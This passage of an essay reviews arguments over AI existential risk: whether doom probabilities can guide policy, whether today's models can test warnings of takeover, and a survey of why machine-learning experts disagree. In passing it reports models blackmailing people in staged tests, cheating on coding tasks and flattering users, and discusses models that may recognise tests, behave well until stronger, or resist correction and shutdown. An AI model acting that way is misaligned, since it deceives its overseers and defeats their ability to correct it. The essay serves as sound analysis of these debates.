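The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they compare an AI forecaster to someone who gives an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, a number nobody would act on without asking where it came from.

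They say a probability can come from three sources: past cases, theory, or personal judgment. Car insurers use past accidents, but nothing like an AI takeover has ever happened. Astronomers have never seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate how often one should from thousands of small impacts and well-understood physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it. That leaves personal judgment, and in the tournament the most worried quarter of experts gave risks at least a hundred times higher than the least worried quarter of superforecasters.

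A good track record would normally help a listener choose between such people. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for exaggerating very small risks. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says q, her expected squared error is (q − p)² higher than if she had said p. Suppose she says 1% for each of a hundred different events whose probability is one in a million. She has overstated every risk by a factor of ten thousand, but her total expected penalty is only about 0.01, the same as for saying 60% once about a fair coin toss. In their own example, one forecaster is perfect and another is perfect except that she never goes below 1%. With squared-error scoring, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better one ahead.

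This is a serious problem for anyone trying to choose between 1% and one in a million, but it matters less for higher estimates. If someone gives each of a hundred similar events a 10% chance and only one happens, her mistake will be obvious. But it is hard to find a hundred events similar to an AI catastrophe.

They also list reasons why forecasters may overestimate the risk. People who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and in some circles giving a high number has become a way to show commitment. That is plausible, but a forecaster may also lower her estimate to avoid looking like a crank. And if no estimate has a basis, low estimates are unfounded too.

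A government that leaves AI companies alone is acting as though the risk is small enough to accept, even if it refuses to name a probability, and someone can fairly ask how it knows. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a democracy needs a better justification for restricting people than for leaving them free, especially when the restrictions are burdensome. They don't object to companies or individuals using such forecasts. Their argument is therefore partly about what entitles a state to act, and a reader could accept everything they say about the forecasts and still disagree with them about when a state may act.

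### Whether today's models can test the warnings

We could ask what the warnings predict about the AI we already have, instead of arguing about probabilities. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI trained by current methods will end up with strange goals of its own, and that once it is more powerful than people it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that this theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They expect a theory about how training works to have consequences that somebody can observe now, even though the superintelligence it warns about doesn't exist yet.

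Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some observations of models blackmailing people in staged tests, cheating on programming tasks, and flattering users or encouraging their delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, not alien ones. They add that millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting against humanity. A colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

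In a point-by-point reply to the essay, a commenter signing as S.K. wrote that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. He added that the best models can probably tell when someone is testing them. If he is right, dangerous and safe models would behave in much the same way for now, and good behaviour would be little evidence that a model is safe.

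If bad behaviour is evidence of danger, good behaviour must be some evidence of safety. How much depends on how common the bad behaviour would be. Suppose a model with dangerous goals has a 10% chance of misbehaving in a certain test, and a safe one has a 5% chance. A failure then doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, while a pass lowers them by only about 5% (0.90/0.95). Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat a few failures as stronger evidence than many passes, as long as they give the passes some weight. Thousands of passes would be strong evidence of safety if the tests were independent, but they aren't independent when the same model can recognise most of them as tests.

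Barnett and colleagues argue that people make technology safe by trying it, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. They think the same process made language models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only while AI is too weak to resist correction, and that after that the safeguards have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They think AI will probably pass through a similar stage, powerful enough to cause trouble but weak enough for people to correct.

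The disagreement is partly about whether an AI's faults would show at the middle stage. If the AI misbehaves as openly as today's models do, its makers can learn from it. If it understands that it will be stronger later, it has a reason to behave well until then. A middle stage that lasts twenty years also leaves time for many more rounds of repair than one that lasts six months. This is another way that being wrong about speed could make forecasters wrong about danger.

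Both sides make much the same predictions about today's models, so the charge of being untestable applies partly to both. The claim that gradual repair will keep working when AI is stronger than people also can't be tested yet. Commenters also accused each side of having money at stake, since Barnett and colleagues run a company that aims to automate all valuable work, and Yudkowsky and Soares are paid by an organisation that warns about AI.

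### Why AI experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can simply turn it off if it misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others saw AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

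The two camps have more in common than this suggests. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone who thinks the risk is 2% may want researchers to work on it and also think that people who say 50% are exaggerating.

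Field found that the least worried respondents knew the least about the theory behind the worry. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field concludes that people communicating about AI safety should start by explaining such concepts.

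Ignorance of the arguments may well make some experts complacent. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and those who find it unconvincing soon stop, so the survey would show the same pattern even if reading changed nobody's mind. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning. A layperson can't tell which kind of ignorance matters more by counting experts.

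The sample was also small and selective. Field wrote to 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

We may soon learn whether existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, as one of the statements Field gave respondents claimed. Only 27% agreed with it. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave it an average of 3.6, academics 2.4 and people in industry 2.3. If it proves true, the safety researchers will have judged what AI can become better than most of their colleagues did, but they could still be wrong about whether people can control it.
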